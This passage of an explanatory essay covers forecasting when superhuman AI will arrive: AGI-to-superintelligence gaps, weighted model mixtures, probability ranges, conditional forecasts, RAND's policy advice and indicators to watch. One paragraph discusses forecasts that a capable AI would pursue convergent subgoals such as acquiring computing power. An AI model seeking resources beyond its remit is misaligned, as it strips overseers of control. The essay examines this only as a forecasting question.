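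Human judges would be less capable than a superhuman system. This matters little when they can check results, such as whether a new drug works, but in philosophy or political strategy they might mistake a better answer for a worse one. The claim could also come true in a world where no one is left to judge it. A forecaster should include such futures in the probability that superhuman intelligence arrives by 2050, even though no one could score the forecast.

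Armstrong and colleagues point out that stating a prediction's assumptions usually weakens it, because the prediction then applies only to futures in which those assumptions hold.

### From AGI to superhuman intelligence

The arrival of AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence need separate forecasts. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a Metaculus question, concerns the time from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. In October 2025, the median of 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. A related question page by Matthew_Barnett (2020) showed a range of about 9 to 135 months. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow fully automated coding in less than a year and a 60% chance that it will follow in less than three. His model had given 26% and 43%, but he raised both figures, partly because the model left out the automation of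 chip design and production.

These gaps start from different milestones, so a forecaster can't add a gap measured from one milestone to a date for another. LEAP's definition of AGI is much more demanding than Metaculus's definition of weak AGI. Adding the Metaculus gap to LEAP's date would count the progress between those two milestones twice and give a later date for superintelligence than either group expects.

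The length of the gap between AGI and superhuman intelligence also depends on why AGI arrived when it did. If AGI arrives in 2030 because of research feedback, the same feedback will probably shorten the next step. If it arrives in 2045 after decades of slow work, the next step may also be slow. A forecaster who adds a typical gap to an AGI forecast ignores this connection.

An average gap can also mislead. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models research feedback in which improvements arrive at random. If the returns to research are high enough, ability becomes infinite after a finite wait, at which point the model breaks down. In an illustration where those returns are uncertain, there is a 74% chance that they are high enough. In those cases the median wait is about 17 months and only 7% of waits exceed ten years, yet the average wait is infinite because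 returns barely above the threshold produce enormous delays. A forecast can avoid this problem by giving the probability of arrival by a fixed date.

### Combining several models

One way to keep the date of AGI and the gap together is to use several complete models of AI progress, each with its own version of both. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose a forecaster is considering three models:

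- In the feedback model, AI soon takes over AI research and progress accelerates. The chance of superhuman intelligence by 2050 is 95%.
- In the slowdown model, AI reaches human level, but shortages of chips and data hold back further progress. The chance is 60%.
- In the missing-ideas model, today's methods stall until someone makes a discovery that nobody can schedule. The chance is 20%.

The forecaster gives the feedback and slowdown models a 40% chance each of being right, and the missing-ideas model 20%. The overall probability is

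0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66.

A forecaster who believed these weights but announced 95% because they preferred the feedback model should expect a Brier score of 0.31 instead of 0.22.

Other weights give quite different answers:

| Feedback | Slowdown | Missing ideas | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

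In this example, moving a tenth of the weight from feedback to missing ideas lowers the answer by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the same weight moves to slowdown. An argument that today's methods lack something essential should therefore worry the forecaster more than an argument that progress will slow down.

The AI Futures Project uses a similar mixture to combine its three methods of estimating when coding will be fully automated, with most of the weight on coding uplift. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of full automation by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to allow for what all three methods might have missed. Such an adjustment is sensible because a mixture can never give a lower probability than the lowest from any of its models, even if they all share a mistake.

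Mixing can make a forecast too uncertain when the models use different evidence. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasts is too spread out. Suppose two doctors start with even odds that a patient has an infection, and each runs an independent test that leaves them 80% sure, or odds of 4 to 1. The average is still 80%, but someone who saw both results would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

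This is less of a worry for AI, because most forecasters look at the same evidence. METR's simpler model, for instance, is based on the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The models do differ, though. In most of its runs, METR's model gives 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, without needing fully automated coding or superhuman research taste.

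*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the calibration of a mixture also depends on how overconfident its components are. If AI forecasters are overconfident, the extra spread from mixing their forecasts may improve calibration. Meteorologists can estimate the best weights from past forecasts and the weather that followed. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman intelligence, so the weights have to come from judgement.

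### One number or a range?

Some people would therefore object to publishing 66%. They prefer imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a set of probabilities. In the example above, the set might range from 40% to 77%.

A forecaster who can't explain why the feedback model deserves a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.3 has no good reason to prefer 66% to a slightly lower figure, and publishing a single number hides this. A range also fits the way people react to weak evidence. If someone with no idea whether pausing AI development would make the eventual outcome safer or more dangerous put the probability of "safer" at exactly 50%, one more respected signature on a petition for a pause should persuade them to favour one. Most people in that position would remain undecided, which a range such as 30% to 70% can represent but a single number can't.

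The best argument for a single number is that people have to act. Suppose a government could spend $18 billion on preparations that would save $30 billion if superhuman intelligence arrived by 2050 and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of arrival is above 60%, so a government with an estimate of 66% should spend the money. If its estimate is a range from 40% to 77%, spending is worthwhile at only some of the probabilities in the range. One common rule for ranges rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, so here it permits both options. The government must still choose one, and critics say its choice will show whether it really believed the probability was above or below 60%.

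Defenders of ranges reply that the government could decide on other grounds, such as which choice is easier to reverse, without pretending to know more about the date. Critics also ask why the range should start at 40% rather than 35%. Defenders mostly concede that the endpoints are vague, but think two rough endpoints misrepresent the evidence less than one exact figure.

Ranges are also harder to score, partly because a forecaster who always announced "0% to 100%" would never be wrong. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that someone with a set of probabilities has a set of expected scores for anything they might report. The Brier score encourages honesty by giving each forecaster one expected score to minimise, so it doesn't directly apply to ranges.

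A forecaster can publish both a single figure and a range. Others can check the single figure against the outcome, and planners can use the range to see which decisions depend on the unsettled argument about weights. Preparations that cost $10 billion and would save $30 billion if superhuman intelligence arrived by 2050 would be worth buying even at a probability of 40%, so a government needn't settle that argument before paying for them.

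### The world after arrival

Forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives should be conditional on its arrival. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the world economy doubles within a single year before 2060 if superhuman intelligence arrives by 2050, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. With a 66% chance of arrival, the overall chance of such a doubling is 0.66 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 27%. It is better to publish the two conditional figures as well, because someone who disagrees with the 66% can still use them.

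The 40% deserves much less trust than the 66%, because it depends on what the system is trying to achieve, who controls it and whether anyone lets it run factories. Past growth rates are little help in predicting any of these. A reasonable range for the 40% might be 5% to 80%.

Physics supports some firmer forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can predict from conservation of energy that every perpetual motion machine will fail, whoever designs it. No AI on Earth will get a reply from Mars in under six minutes, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes each way. Such forecasts are safe but rule out very little that people care about. A forecaster can also easily mistake the limits of present engineering for laws of nature.

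Forecasts that a capable system will reach a known goal, or pursue convergent subgoals such as acquiring computing power, are more informative but less certain. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Omohundro's argument for such subgoals works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. A forecaster might reasonably give these forecasts a high probability, but not 99%.

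A detailed story about the years after superhuman intelligence arrives is a scenario, not a forecast. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of coming true. Adding an eleventh step can only lower that chance, even if it makes the story more vivid and easier to believe.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that their scenario shows AGI arriving at roughly the date they consider most likely, while the team's median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. These are compatible because someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability on later years. Readers can use such a scenario to check which of their plans would fail if it happened, even if they don't believe it will.

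### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI in the same way, to decide which scenarios need a plan. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, for which military planners prepare without first agreeing how likely it is. They also rank the evidence about timelines by its robustness:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs more than computing power |
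| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and the groups asked are biased |
| Steady gains from more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Particular predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in inputs matter |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how quickly AI will spread |

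The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. Even so, the high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems generous. Forecasters read one another, and many changed their minds because of the same few models, so the movement is less independent than it looks.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose triggers for reassessment in advance. One of their examples is AI that completes several-week software projects without help. This trigger needs a more precise definition, because AI has probably met it on tasks that are easy to check but not on messier ones. Sarma and colleagues caution against automatic responses, since AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones without dramatic changes in policy, and people argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. The caution is fair, but governments can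 easily ignore a trigger that doesn't commit them to anything, so they could at least commit to a review within, say, thirty days.

Their other main recommendation is to link forecasts to choices, so they favour conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by some year with and without a treaty. Different policies also need different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, before its release, whereas help for displaced workers can wait for measured job losses if the government has already prepared the programmes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) links a forecast to a choice. It treats the arrival of a very capable AGI before 2030 as plausible, and therefore calls for an "anytime" approach to safety that developers could put in place if timelines prove short.

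Preparing for early dates has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research. Nobody can count the inventions lost this way. Sarma and colleagues therefore prioritise measures that would be useful on almost any timeline, such as hiring government staff who can test advanced AI.

The main limit of this advice is that watching and adjusting works only if there is enough time. In early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations would not be ready if it arrived that soon.

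In the model by Li and colleagues, if each improvement doubles AI's ability, there is a 90% chance that the remaining time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current doubling time, given their illustrative figure for the returns to research. That is 10 to 32 months when doublings take 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months when they take one month. As the remaining time shrinks, the uncertainty stays just as large relative to it. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year must begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months.

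Waiting for proof of acceleration would use up most of the time available. Li and colleagues' approximate formula implies that an observer needs about eight such improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate, even if the observer knows the initial rate and the strength of any acceleration. By then, only about 12% of the originally expected time would remain. They offer these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, and a real observer could also look at company records or interview staff. But the calculation is a good reason to begin slow preparations before the evidence is conclusive.

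### What to watch

An indicator helps a forecaster judge the claim about 2050 only if the competing models give it different probabilities. Suppose the feedback model in the invented mixture gives a 60% chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2027, the slowdown model 30% and the missing-ideas model 10%. If this happens, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights become 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, and the chance of superhuman intelligence by 2050 rises from 66% to 80%. If it doesn't happen, the chance falls to 57%.

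The same method works for other indicators, though the size of each change depends on the models:

| Indicator | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | It passes half and progress speeds up | It passes half and progress doesn't speed up |
| Time horizons on AI companies' own work | They keep doubling every few months | Each doubling starts to take years |
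| Tasks that need judgement or new kinds of reasoning | AI improves on them as fast as on checkable tasks | AI stays weak at them through several generations |
| Larger training runs | They keep producing large gains | The gains shrink as spending rises |
| Government limits on AI | Countries abandon them | Countries enforce a ban lasting decades |

AI's share of research is probably the most informative of these, but only if the pace of progress is tracked too. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. If AI did most of the research and progress still didn't accelerate, the feedback model would lose much of its support.

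A high score on a single reasoning test should change the estimate much less. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were meant to resist memorisation, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on them. Sarma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected better abstract reasoning or a method suited to the puzzles. Steady improvement across several unrelated tests, including ones that companies have never seen, would be better evidence.

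Some important indicators have little bearing on when superhuman intelligence will arrive. National productivity figures show how quickly businesses are adopting AI, so they matter more for a claim that AI will have remade the economy by 2050. Tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons should affect security policy immediately, even if they barely change the estimate for 2050.

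The passing of time is evidence too. Suppose that the feedback model gives an 80% chance of superhuman intelligence by the end of 2035, the slowdown model 20% and the missing-ideas model 5%. The mixture then gives 41% by that date. If 2035 ends without it, the chance of arrival by 2050 falls from 66% to

(0.66 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 42%.

A forecaster who still gives 66% at the start of 2036 needs some other evidence to justify it.
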